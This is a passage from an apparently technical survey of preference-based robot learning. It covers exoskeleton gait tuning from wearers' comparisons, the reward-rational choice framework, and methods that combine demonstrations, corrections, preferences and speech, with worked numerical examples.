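Most user studies compare two non-random rules for choosing pairs, so they can't show whether either beats random pairs. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) included random pairs in a study of robot mini-golf. Ten people each gave private scores to eight targets and then compared pairs of shots. The robot didn't know where the targets were and had to learn a reward from only the speed and angle of the shot. Each person answered 15 questions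 per method.

| Reward model | Choice of questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum of features | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The differences between the first row and the others were statistically significant. But each person answered only five test questions, so the gap in predictions is between 37 and 31 correct answers out of 50. The ratings are more persuasive, because people were judging what the robot had learned to do. The last row shows that good questions can't make up for an unsuitable model. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest for an extreme shot, so a robot using that model could never learn to aim at a target in the middle.

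How well chosen questions do against random ones also depends on the behaviours used in the test. Bıyık and colleagues note that random questions can look as good as chosen ones, or better, if most of the test behaviours are uninteresting, because random questions are mostly about such behaviours too. They deliberately used varied behaviours in their simulations.

Brochu and colleagues' study of rendered materials also found that chosen questions worked better than random ones, but the two studies had only 15 participants in total. Both also used options that a few numbers could describe, and simulations suggest that the benefit of choosing questions can depend on this. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 random questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10 per cent, compared with 563 chosen by information gain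 and 413 chosen by a new rule that looks ahead. But as the number of features grew, information gain lost its advantage over random selection, and with the most features tested it needed more questions.

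## Fitting a walking gait to a person's preferences

Comparing gaits, or ways of walking, takes time and effort because a person has to walk in each one. Someone in an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves or assists the legs, may manage about thirty short walks in an hour. Every extra setting multiplies the number of gaits a program has to choose from. Engineers who tune walking robots can also run only a limited number of trials, but they can often measure how good a walk is.

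### Tuning a robot dog for speed

In *Automatic Gait Optimization with Gaussian Process Regression* (2007), Lizotte, Wang and colleagues tuned the walk of AIBO, a small four-legged robot made by Sony. Setting every joint angle at every moment would take more than a thousand numbers, so they used a walk engine, a program that generates the whole motion from a short list of numbers, and varied 15 of them. A Gaussian process predicted the robot's speed from these 15 numbers. To test a walk, the robot went back and forth between two landmarks for about a minute and estimated its speed from how quickly each landmark grew in its camera image.

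The program then tried whichever walk was most likely to beat the fastest one so far. Suppose the record is 0.28 metres per second. A slight variation on the record walk has a predicted speed of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives it a 16 per cent chance of being faster. An unfamiliar walk has a predicted speed of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives it only a 5 per cent chance, so the program picks the variation. Expected improvement, the rule in Brochu and colleagues' tool for artists, would pick the unfamiliar walk because it could beat the record by much more.

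After 120 tests, or about two hours, the robot reached 0.285 metres per second. A hill-climbing method, which tries small changes and moves in the direction that seems best, reached only 0.248 in 321 tests, and random choices reached 0.230. The most efficient earlier method for AIBO needed nine robot-hours, though on a different surface and with a different walk engine.

Lizotte and colleagues ran their method twice, with different assumptions about how much speeds vary. One run produced a walk with short, quick steps and the other a walk with longer, slower strides. At 0.281 and 0.285 metres per second, speed gives almost no reason to choose between them, but a person strapped into the legs would certainly notice the difference.

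### Why comfort has no such number

Atalante, an exoskeleton from the company Wandercraft, has 12 motorised joints and lets people with paralysed legs walk without crutches. The energy a wearer burns, which researchers can calculate from the wearer's breath, is a poor measure of comfort because Atalante does the walking itself. Tucker (2023) reports in *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices* that eight able-bodied people used about as much energy when they tried to follow the exoskeleton's motion as when they let it carry them. In the 2020 study of exoskeleton gaits, Tucker and colleagues measured energy use while people compared gaits and found no correlation with the wearers' preferences.

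The machine's own energy use is no better a guide. Engineers often minimise it when designing a gait, but nobody has established how it relates to what the wearer feels.

### From step length to joint angles

The researchers describe a gait for Atalante with a few settings that a wearer can understand: the length, duration, width and height of a step, and how far the pelvis tilts sideways (roll) and forwards (pitch). Motors can't follow these settings directly, so a program works out how each joint's angle should change during the step. It represents each joint's motion as a Bézier polynomial, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a few coefficients. A gait for AMBER-3M, a simpler two-legged robot with four motors, uses six coefficients per motor, or 24 in all.

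The program searches for the coefficients with the lowest cost, such as the energy the machine uses per metre, among those that meet three conditions:

- The step has the requested length, duration and so on.
- The joints and motors stay within their physical limits.
- When the foot hits the ground, the motion leads back into the start of the same cycle.

The last condition makes the walk repeatable. When a foot strikes the ground, the speed of the joints changes abruptly, and if the new speeds didn't match the start of the next step, the errors could build up until the machine fell. If the condition is met and the controller follows the curves closely, the walking is provably stable, at least in the mathematical model. The controller also uses the position of the joints, instead of a clock, to determine its place on the curves, so the motion slows down if something slows the wearer.

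Calculating a gait takes too long to do between walks, so researchers compute one beforehand for every point on a grid of settings and store the gaits in a gait library. The learning program then only has to choose which gait to load.

### Comparisons and suggestions

Tucker and colleagues built CoSpar for this job by extending Self-Sparring, the duelling-bandit algorithm that uses Thompson sampling to choose both sides of each comparison. CoSpar gets more information from each walk in two ways.

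The wearer compares each gait with the one just before it. This gives 19 comparisons from 20 gaits, whereas splitting them into separate pairs would give 10. Comparing each gait with earlier ones too would give more, but people had difficulty remembering more than two at once.

Second, the wearer can suggest an improvement, called coactive feedback. After a walk, the wearer may ask for steps 10 or 20 per cent longer or shorter. The program finds the gait that matches the request and records it as better than the one the wearer has just tried. Since the wearer has never felt the suggested gait, the program can give this feedback less weight than a comparison between gaits the wearer has tried. Yang and colleagues later used a similar method to turn sentences into comparisons.

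In each round, the program loads the gait that scores highest on one random draw from the Gaussian process. The wearer walks until they feel ready to judge, and can say they have no preference.

In simulations on 100 invented utility functions, suggestions sped up learning regardless of how the program grouped the comparisons. However, the simulated wearer used the utility function itself to work out which change would help, whereas a real wearer may ask for longer steps and then find them worse.

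Three able-bodied people then used CoSpar to find their preferred step length from 15 options between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each took 20 walks, and CoSpar narrowed the choice to a small range after about five. To check the result, the researchers had each person walk at the step lengths with the highest, average and lowest predicted utility, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked them as CoSpar had predicted. Random guessing would match all three rankings about once in 216 tries.

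That is good evidence that the program learned something about each person, but the test is fairly easy. A program could pass it by separating good step lengths from bad ones, even if the length it predicted to be best were a couple of centimetres off. One of the three people repeated the experiment with two settings at a time (step length with duration, and step length with width), and the blind rankings again agreed with the predictions.

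### Six settings, one line at a time

CoSpar calculates a utility for every gait in the library. With ten values for each of six settings, the library would have a million gaits, and the calculation would need a matrix with a million rows. Even with four settings, each update takes inconveniently long for a person waiting in the exoskeleton.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues solved this with LineCoSpar, an algorithm described in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), which considers only a small subset of the possible gaits in each round. The program draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest predicted utility so far and marks evenly spaced gaits along it. It then calculates utilities for these gaits and for those the wearer has already tried or suggested. Each round adds at most two gaits that the wearer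 has tried or suggested. With 20 points on the line, the thirtieth round therefore involves at most 20 + 2 × 29 = 78 gaits, however many settings there are.

A line can also run diagonally, changing several settings at once. This suits preferences that are linked, for example when someone who likes short steps also likes quick ones.

Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton each walked in Atalante for about an hour. After 30 walks, the program compared its predicted best gait with four random ones. The wearers were not told that the learning had ended.

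| Wearer | Height | Predicted best step length | Predicted best step duration | Times the wearer preferred the predicted best gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 m | 8.4 cm | 0.94 s | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 1.67 m | 13.6 cm | 1.04 s | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 1.64 m | 13.7 cm | 0.92 s | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 1.80 m | 12.7 cm | 0.99 s | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 1.63 m | 16.1 cm | 1.05 s | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 1.66 m | 17.7 cm | 1.11 s | 4 of 4 |

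The predicted best step lengths cover almost the whole available range, and a designer could not have guessed them from people's bodies, since the tallest wearer got the shortest steps. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but the spread is a good reason to ask each person what they prefer.

Overall, wearers preferred the predicted gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83 per cent. A gait better than only 83 per cent of the library would do as well on average, so the test doesn't show that the program found anyone's favourite. The program seems to have failed altogether for the fourth wearer, although four comparisons are very few to judge by.

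Tucker and colleagues also looked for a formula to explain the choices. A walker is statically stable if its weight always stays over its feet, and dynamically stable if part of each step is closer to a controlled fall. A measure that favours static stability correctly predicted all of wearer 5's test choices but only half of wearer 1's. A measure that favours dynamic stability predicted all of wearer 1's choices but only 12.5 per cent of wearer 5's, so designing every gait around either measure would suit only one of these two people.

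### Mapping comfort while avoiding the worst gaits

CoSpar and LineCoSpar concentrate on gaits the wearer seems to like, so they learn little about the rest. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to learn the wearer's preferences across all the gaits, which could help engineers understand what makes walking comfortable. Choosing gaits by information gain would achieve this, but it would also keep putting people into gaits they hate.

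In ROIAL, the wearer therefore labels each gait after walking with it, as well as comparing it with the last one. "Very bad" means that the wearer feels unsafe or so uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait. "Bad" gaits are unpleasant but not alarming, "neutral" ones are acceptable, and a "good" gait is one the wearer would happily use for a long time. A choice among four labels can carry up to 2 bits of information, while a comparison can carry only 1.

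The labels correspond to ranges of utility. The program skips a gait if

predicted utility + λ × standard deviation ≤ b,

where b is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad", and λ sets how cautious the program is. Suppose b is −1 and λ is 0.45. A gait with a predicted utility of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 scores −0.93, so the program may still try it, although "very bad" is its most likely label. Once other walks have reduced the standard deviation to 0.3, the score is −1.07 and the program leaves the gait alone.

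With a negative λ, uncertainty counts against a gait. In simulations, a λ of −0.45 led to far fewer very bad walks and did not make the map less accurate elsewhere. According to the paper, the experiments with people used +0.45, so uncertainty counted in a gait's favor. This is tolerable only because a very bad gait on Atalante is unpleasant but not catastrophic.

Three able-bodied people each took 30 walks, with gaits chosen from 1,750 options, and then 10 more to test the program's predictions. Most of the labels they gave were within one category of the predicted label. This is a weak standard, because predicting "neutral" every time would have missed only the "very bad" labels, and the program was designed to leave out gaits it predicted would be very bad.

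The maps showed that all three people strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or the least pelvis pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Pelvis pitch most influenced the answers of the one person who had never worn an exoskeleton, while step duration and pelvis roll mattered more to the other two. Experience may change what people notice, or these three people may have had different tastes.

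### Wearers with paraplegia

Atalante is for people who can't move their legs, and their preferences may well differ from those of able-bodied volunteers. Tucker tried the combined method with two people who had complete paraplegia. One had spent more than 300 hours in the exoskeleton and the other fewer than 30. Their gaits came from a different library, certified for clinical use in Europe, with three settings: step length, steps per minute, and how far the wearer's weight shifts forwards or backwards.

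On the first day, each person took 15 walks with ROIAL, which produced a rough map of their preferences. On the second day, LineCoSpar started from that map and searched for the person's favourite gait, over 15 walks for one person and 25 for the other. Both people rested every 20 minutes to prevent pressure sores. Their rough maps looked alike, but their final gaits differed, at 74 and 80 steps per minute.

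Both people labelled the final gait "good" without knowing that the program had picked it as the best. This is encouraging but proves very little, because each person tested the final gait only once and no other gait served as a comparison. The operator also decided when to stop searching, and would tend to stop after a run of good walks.

### Robots with an operator as judge

The person comparing gaits can also watch from outside the machine. Tucker used LineCoSpar to tune AMBER-3M, a robot that walks on a treadmill, from an operator's comparisons. The program varied five settings, including speed, step length and how high the foot lifts. The operator preferred gaits that let the robot walk at all, then those that withstood pushes and changes in treadmill speed, then quiet ones, and finally natural-looking ones.

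The robot walked well after 30 rounds. The team then fitted it with springy legs but kept computing gaits as if the legs were rigid. Many of the first gaits failed, but after 50 rounds the operator had found stable ones. Comparisons can compensate for a faulty model because the operator judges the real robot rather than the simulated one.

The gaits the operator rated highest also used little energy for the distance they covered, although the operator couldn't measure this. With rigid legs, energy use relative to distance was 0.26 for the top-rated gait and 0.74 for the lowest-rated. But it was 0.95 for a gait in the middle of the ratings, so the ratings did not simply follow energy use.

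The same approach can tune a controller's gains, the numbers that set how strongly the motors correct an error. The legs drift off course if the gains are too low, and the motors chatter if they are too high. Cassie, a more complex two-legged robot, had 12 gains with eight possible values each, or about 69 billion combinations. After two hours and 100 rounds, Cassie's motors no longer chattered and its legs followed the planned motion much more closely. Tucker reports that this worked for both an expert and someone with no experience, although an expert had chosen the range for each gain.

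On the A1, a four-legged robot, the operator had to balance speed against safety. The robot walked towards a goal past obstacles, and a safety filter adjusted its speed and direction as little as possible while enforcing a rule. Let h measure roughly how far the robot is from hitting an obstacle. In its simplest form, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

With α = 0.5 and 0.4 metres to spare, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres per second. With α = 5, the limit at that distance is 2 metres per second. The robot's top speed was 0.3 metres per second, so the rule wouldn't slow it until it was 6 centimetres away. Three other numbers add margins for errors in the robot's movements and in where it thinks the obstacles are.

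With safety margins derived from theory to cover the worst case, the robot stopped short of the obstacles and made no progress. The operator instead compared settings and labelled them safe or unsafe, for 30 rounds in simulation, seven indoors and three on grass. In simulation, the preferred setting took the robot between the obstacles with only minor violations of the safety limit. The preferred α was 3 after simulation and 5 by the end, the highest value the program could choose. The operator's choice gave up the mathematical guarantee and relied on a judgement that the robot looked safe in the tests so far.

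In another experiment, an able-bodied wearer compared ways for Atalante to turn on the spot. After 100 rounds, the operator thought the result was comparable to a turn that an expert had taken about two months to tune by hand. Tucker describes the settings for the two turns as very close, except for the shift in the wearer's weight. They match in the angle and timing of the turn, but one lifts the feet by 5 centimetres and the other has a lift setting of zero. Different settings can evidently feel much the same, just as the AIBO's two walks were equally fast.

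### Whether people prefer what saves them energy

Energy matters more in exoskeletons that only assist the wearer's muscles. If people preferred the settings that save the most energy, their preferences could guide the tuning, without the breathing mask and long measurements that energy-based tuning requires.

Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, let wearers tune a hip exoskeleton themselves. The device pushes the thighs forwards and backwards. Eleven healthy people wore it on a treadmill and used a thumbstick to adjust four timings: the moments of strongest push in each direction and the moments when the push reverses. They stopped when they were satisfied, after about 11 minutes and 30 settings on average. Their choices varied widely, by as much as 22.5 per cent of a stride for one timing.

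With their chosen settings, people used 16.6 per cent less energy than they did wearing the exoskeleton with its assistance turned off. The researchers estimate that the saving would be 13.1 per cent compared with not wearing it. When they moved each timing 4 or 8 per cent of a stride earlier or later, energy use didn't change significantly. Many settings near the chosen ones therefore save about the same energy, so people must have had other reasons for choosing among them.

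The plateau also makes it hard to attribute the energy saving to personal tuning. The experiment compared personal settings to no assistance, not to one standard setting for everyone. A standard setting that differed from someone's choice by no more than 8 per cent of a stride might have saved them just as much energy. It would have been less suitable for people whose choices were far from the average.

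Earlier work on ankle exoskeletons supports the idea that these preferences are real. Schäfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people adjusted the strength and timing of the push at the ankle without seeing the values, and reliably found the same preferred settings again. That experiment didn't measure energy use, but they also cite a study in which preferred assistance did not necessarily go with lower energy use.

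In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a program to search for the hip exoskeleton settings a wearer prefers. The wearer compares two settings in each round, and a Gaussian process learns from the answers. The program picks more candidate settings from regions the wearer seems to like, and explores widely at first but less later. It tuned six parameters in 20 rounds, and its predictions matched 90.7 per cent of wearers' choices in a final check. On a treadmill and outdoors, the chosen settings reduced energy use by 14.5 to 15.4 per cent and heart rate by 6.3 to 7.6 per cent, compared with unassisted walking.

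LineCoSpar handled six settings in 2020, with 30 walks instead of the 40 that 20 pairs require. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present six settings as an advance on earlier preference methods, which they say typically handled up to four. Their outdoor testing, where people walk at changing speeds, is the stronger part of their work. The setting a person prefers on a treadmill may not be the one they prefer on a path, and *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* addresses this with a method that learns how preferences vary with walking conditions.

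These results are consistent with the lack of any link between energy and preference on Atalante. People whose own muscles are working can feel when assistance makes walking easier, so they will usually prefer a setting that helps to one that doesn't. Atalante's wearers do hardly any of the work, so they feel little effort.

There is less evidence for artificial limbs. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* describes a simple way for patients to adjust the stiffness of a prosthetic ankle. The method identifies their preferred stiffness consistently and needs no expensive equipment. The paper also notes that nobody knows how preferred settings relate to standard clinical tests, such as the time a patient takes to walk ten metres. Without knowing this, clinicians and insurers have little basis for treating a patient's preference as evidence that a device is working.

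### A gait that improves with practice

Although researchers often describe this work alongside reinforcement learning, CoSpar and its successors solve a bandit problem. The program picks a gait, the wearer judges the whole walk, and the next round starts afresh. Because the program doesn't have to track states or work out which moment of the walk led to the judgment, 20 or 30 answers can be enough. Choosing among whole gaits also makes exploration fairly safe on Atalante, since every gait in the library was calculated to keep the walker stable.

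However, a bandit learns a setting rather than a policy, like the Gaussian process that scored only the mug's height. It can't learn to shorten the step when the wearer stumbles, so any such reaction has to come from the controller that engineers built beforehand. It also can't find a gait that isn't in the library, and if the wearer's favourite lies outside the range of settings, it will return a gait at the edge of that range.

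The most doubtful assumption is that each round leaves the wearer unchanged, since people get tired and learn to use the machine. In one study that Schäfer and colleagues cite, people needed about 109 minutes of walking over several days before further practice no longer significantly reduced their energy use. The LineCoSpar volunteers had about one hour, so the program may have learned beginners' preferences.

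Suppose a wearer would always rate one gait 5, but would rate another 3 on the first day and 8 after a few hours of practice. The program compares 5 with 3 and soon stops offering the second gait, so the wearer never gets enough practice to prefer it. A full reinforcement learner could treat the wearer's experience as part of the state and accept lower ratings now for higher ones later. But it would need many more walks, and probably data from many people, to learn how people change with practice.

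A simpler precaution would be to give old answers less weight. CoSpar's model already allows a separate noise level for each answer, so a designer could treat the early ones as less reliable. This would help the program adapt after preferences change, but not predict the change. Tucker and colleagues list changing preferences as a problem for future work.

The number of participants is also smaller than it appears. The CoSpar, LineCoSpar and ROIAL experiments had three, six and three able-bodied wearers, but Tucker counts eight able-bodied people in total, so some must have taken part more than once. The two hip-exoskeleton studies from 2026 tested their settings over short periods, and none of this work followed people long enough to find out whether a preferred gait is good for their joints, muscles or recovery.

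Comfort and recovery may even conflict. Tucker describes a study in which mice with severed spinal cords recovered their stepping better when training gave them partial help and let their movements vary. The researchers suspected that a fixed motion trains the spinal cord to stop contributing. A person regaining the use of their legs might still prefer the gait that does all the work for them, and nothing would lead a program that learns from walks a few minutes apart to offer a different one.

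## Comparing and combining kinds of guidance

People who walked in the Atalante exoskeleton compared gaits, asked for longer or shorter steps, and labelled gaits as good or bad. A program can combine these kinds of feedback if it treats them all as evidence about the same utility function. Jeon and colleagues extend this idea to almost anything a person does around a robot.

### One belief from several signals

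Their framework, reward-rational choice, treats every signal as a choice that tends towards higher reward. If r is one of the rewards the person might have in mind, the probability that they choose option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)).

Here r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option stands for, and the sum runs over every option the person had. The number β describes how reliably they choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average. The formula gives the most random pattern of choices that fits this assumption.

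The designer has to specify the options and what each one stands for:

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What their choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one carry to another | Chosen the other | The carry they chose |
| Demonstrates a path | Demonstrated any other path | The demonstrated path |
| Pushes the arm | Pushed it differently or not at all | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
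| Says "no" | Said "good" | The path they had expected |
| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | What the robot does with it in the situations they tested |
| Leaves a carpet spotless | Walked on it | Any route that avoids the carpet |

The last row involves no teaching at all. If people have always walked round a carpet, the robot can infer that it should too.

Suppose the arm is about to carry the mug high over the laptop. The robot considers two rewards equally likely, one in which the person cares only about the laptop and one in which they care only about keeping the mug low. The person can do nothing, push the arm sideways or push it down. A sideways push also makes the arm sag a little.

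| Option | Resulting path | Reward if the laptop matters | Reward if height matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | High, over the laptop | 0 | 0 |
| Push sideways | Slightly lower, round the laptop | 2 | 1 |
| Push down | Low, over the laptop | 0 | 2 |

The person pushes sideways. With β = 1, the probability of that push is e² / (1 + e² + 1) = 0.787 if the laptop matters and e / (1 + e + e²) = 0.245 if height matters. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the laptop matters rises from 50 per cent to 0.787 / (0.787 + 0.245) = 76 per cent.

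The robot then shows the person two carries, one high and round the laptop, the other low and over it. The person prefers the first. If the laptop matters, the rewards are 2 and 0, and the probability of this answer is 0.881. If height matters, the rewards are 0 and 2, and the probability is 0.119. The robot's belief that the laptop matters becomes

0.763 × 0.881 / (0.763 × 0.881 + 0.237 × 0.119) = 96 per cent.

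The order of the two signals doesn't matter because the program multiplies the probabilities. This assumes that each signal depends only on the reward, not on the other signals.

### Demonstrations before comparisons

Since all the signals update the same belief, a robot can also choose which kind to ask for next. Jeon and colleagues tested this on simulated grids of 25 × 25 coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours. In each of ten rounds, the program asked for either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it estimated would rule out more of the possible rewards. It asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later. The mixture led to better behaviour on new grids than demonstrations alone, and needed fewer rounds than comparisons alone. However, the simulated teacher's demonstrations were always perfect, which probably made them look more useful than those of a person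 moving a heavy robot arm.

Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents also learned from demonstrations before preferences. A general argument for this order is that a robot can design its questions around whatever it is still unsure about, so questions are more useful later, whereas the person chooses what to demonstrate. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a proof that the robot should collect unprompted signals, such as demonstrations, before asking questions.

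In 2022, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues had people teach a robot through both demonstrations and answers to preference questions. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reports that demonstrations alone gave the robot limited data, and that adding preference questions improved its performance and its users' satisfaction.

### Three signals and one network

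Mehta and Losey train one reward model on a person's demonstrations, corrections and preferences. The model is a neural network, so nobody has to list the relevant features beforehand. To learn from a demonstration, the program generates many random, smooth variations of the demonstrated path and trains the network to score the original above all of them. It treats a correction similarly, but also trains the network to score the corrected section above the one it replaced. For a preference, it uses only the paths the person saw, since the better of two bad paths may still be worse than its variations.

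The randomly bent paths are a guess at what the person chose not to do. If a demonstration passes a few centimetres too close to the laptop, some of the bent paths are better, but the network still learns to score them lower than the demonstration.

Once it has a reward, the program calculates a path directly from the geometry of the arm. Reinforcement learning would need trial and error, which is slow and possibly unsafe with a person holding on to the robot.

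In simulation, 15 programs acting as teachers each gave six signals per task. The robot behaved better after two signals of each of the three kinds than after six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Besides variety, the timing of updates may also have helped. The robot received all its demonstrations before it updated its reward, but it updated after each correction, so later corrections could address its remaining mistakes.

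Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the user, and scooping and pouring. Each person used the combined method and three others, giving six signals with each. The combined method did significantly better than all three on the task of keeping away from the user. On the other two tasks it beat two of them, but its lead over a form of behavioural cloning was not significant. People rated it the best learner but didn't find it significantly easier to teach. Their answers about whether they liked giving several kinds of feedback hardly differed between methods. No group taught the same network with only one kind of signal, so the study can't show that mixing signals helped people.

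### A push and a sentence

In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed that when a person pushes a robot, the robot should change its reward as well as its path. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the model assumes that people push towards higher reward but avoid large pushes because they take effort. After a push, the robot changes each weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule and builds on it.

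This rule can't separate the changes a person intended from the unintended ones. If a push lowers the arm while moving it away from the laptop, the robot changes its weights for both distance and height, even if the person never thought about height.

QuickLAP uses speech to sort this out. Someone pushes the robot and says, for example, "Stay away from the laptop." One language model marks which features the sentence is about. A second estimates how much each weight should change and how confident it is. The program then changes each weight by

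(vΔ + m) / (pv + 1),

where Δ is the effect of the push on the feature, m is the change suggested by the sentence, v is the uncertainty about the sentence, and p is how firmly the robot holds on to the old weight.

Suppose Δ is 1, m is 3 and p is 1. If the sentence is clear, with v = 0.1, the weight changes by 3.1 / 1.1 = 2.8, close to the 3 that the sentence suggests. If it is vague, with v = 10, the weight changes by 13 / 11 = 1.2, close to the 1 that the push suggests. For a feature the sentence doesn't mention, the program sets p much higher. With p = 100, m = 0 and v = 10, the same push changes the weight by only 0.01.

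In a simulated task with a robot arm, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. A version that used only the language model's estimate had about the same error, 0.043, but the language model had information about what the push did, so this version did not rely on language alone. On a simulated road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with pushes alone, 0.30 when language only selected the features, and 0.08 with QuickLAP.

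Steering corrections mattered more with ordinary users. Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice, and QuickLAP learned significantly more accurately than its language-only version or steering alone. The participants also ranked it above both. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the car's features, so the program relied more on the steering. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the spoken instruction limited the effect of the steering mistake. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model used the scene to interpret it correctly.

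People found QuickLAP more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use. The researchers showed participants the behaviour to teach, so the study didn't test whether the method can learn individual preferences. Processing each correction took about three to six seconds, so the new reward would come too late to stop a mug that is already tipping.

### Judging an action or naming the next one

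A robot that accepts several signals still depends on how well people give each one. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluative and informative advice on Mountain Car, the valley task that Knox and Stone used to test TAMER. Ten students gave evaluative advice, pressing "yes" to add 1 to the car's reward for its last action or "no" to subtract 1. Another ten gave informative advice, pressing "left" or "right" to choose the car's next action. Everyone heard the best strategy beforehand and had about half a second to respond at each step. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired of teaching.

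The informative group gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.04) and at almost twice the rate (p = 0.11). Their advice was also about twice as accurate, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in steps and rate are less certain. Bignold and colleagues count p-values up to 0.1146 as significant, which is exactly the value for one of their comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in rate is not significant.

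They suspect that slow reactions explain much of the gap in accuracy. The best direction in Mountain Car stays the same until the car stops and turns, so a "left" that arrives one step late is usually still right. An untrained car switches between actions almost at random, so a late "no" is often applied to an action that the person would have approved. The informative group made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes. In a task where the best direction changed at every step, they might have lost their advantage. TAMER's method of sharing credit among recent actions might also have narrowed the gap.

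The test also favoured informative advice because the students already knew the solution. Naming the right action is harder than judging one when the teacher doesn't know what to do, as with the people who trained Deep TAMER to bowl better than they could. But naming it can give the learner more information. With eight possible actions, naming the best one provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while a yes or no provides at most 1. What Najar and Chetouani call corrective feedback both implies that the last action was wrong and gives the right one.

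About two thirds of the evaluative group's signals were positive. The car lost 1 point at every step, and a "yes" exactly cancelled that loss, so frequent positive feedback would have given the car little incentive to take fewer steps.

The study did not focus on which cars learned better, and on that question Bignold and colleagues cite Griffith and colleagues' experiments with Advise. But those experiments gave every learner the same "right" and "wrong" labels, so they compared ways of using feedback, not kinds of advice.

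### Preferences the robot can't represent

A robot that combines signals relies on the assumptions behind each of them. In the worked example, the sideways push was good evidence about the laptop because the person could have pushed down instead. Suppose the arm was too stiff to push down, so the person's only alternative was to do nothing. The push then has a probability of 0.881 if the laptop matters and 0.731 if height matters, so the robot should be only 55 per cent sure that the laptop matters. A robot that didn't know about the stiffness would still be 76 per cent sure.

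A more serious problem arises when the true reason for a push is not one the robot considers. Suppose the robot has no feature for the laptop and is learning only whether the person wants the mug low or high. The sideways push lowers the arm slightly, so if the person's alternative was to do nothing, the robot becomes 73 per cent sure that the person wants the mug low. More pushes of the same kind would make it more confident, although the person doesn't care about height.

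As Wang and Fitzgerald describe it, the remedy proposed by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues is to estimate how confident the robot can be that its current model explains a correction. If no reward the robot can represent explains the push, the robot should learn little from it. Lowering β has this effect in the example. With β = 0.1, the push raises the robot's belief that the person wants the mug low only from 50 to 52 per cent. This stops the robot from learning something false, but it still doesn't learn about the laptop.

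The robot needs a richer set of possible rewards to learn about the laptop. Mehta and Losey compared their network with two feature-based methods, Coactive and FERL. Coactive treats its list of features as complete, while FERL requires the person to give ten extra demonstrations of each missing feature. Simulated teachers gave one demonstration and 19 corrections for each of three tasks: staying near a table, avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright.

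When the robot knew every relevant feature, the network had no advantage, and on the cup task it did worse than both other methods. When the robot knew only the distance to the goal, the network did better than both on the laptop and cup tasks. Coactive had interpreted every correction as information about the distance to the goal. When the robot knew no features, the network did best on all three tasks. A correct list of features therefore reduces the data needed, though an incomplete list can be worse than having none.

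### What teachers believe about the learner

Teachers also have a model of the robot, and it can be wrong. Dallas and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and noted when each robot updated what it had learned: never, once at the end, after each episode or at every step. They compared the timing of these updates with what the teacher could see.

People relied mainly on a robot's behaviour to judge whether it was learning. In some studies, the robot only followed a script, but its gaze and responses looked attentive. Its teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it, but this effort was wasted because the robot learned nothing. In another study, the robot changed position between demonstrations, although it did not learn until after the session. Its teachers put more value on showing it varied examples, and it learned better as a result. A misleading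 cue can therefore improve teaching if it leads people to do something the robot can use.

A mistaken teacher also makes signals harder to interpret. Someone who thinks the robot ignored a push may push harder next time. A robot that measures the effect of each push would then overestimate how much the person cares about the laptop.

Dallas and colleagues recommend matching a robot's cues to what it is actually learning, and having it ask for help when an answer is most useful. Showing people more of the learning process improves their understanding but can take more effort, for example if they have to answer questions or label data. The review is limited because it covers a small, non-systematic selection of studies, and because Dallas and colleagues used how each robot showed its progress to infer what teachers perceived.

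### When a simpler model of the teacher works better

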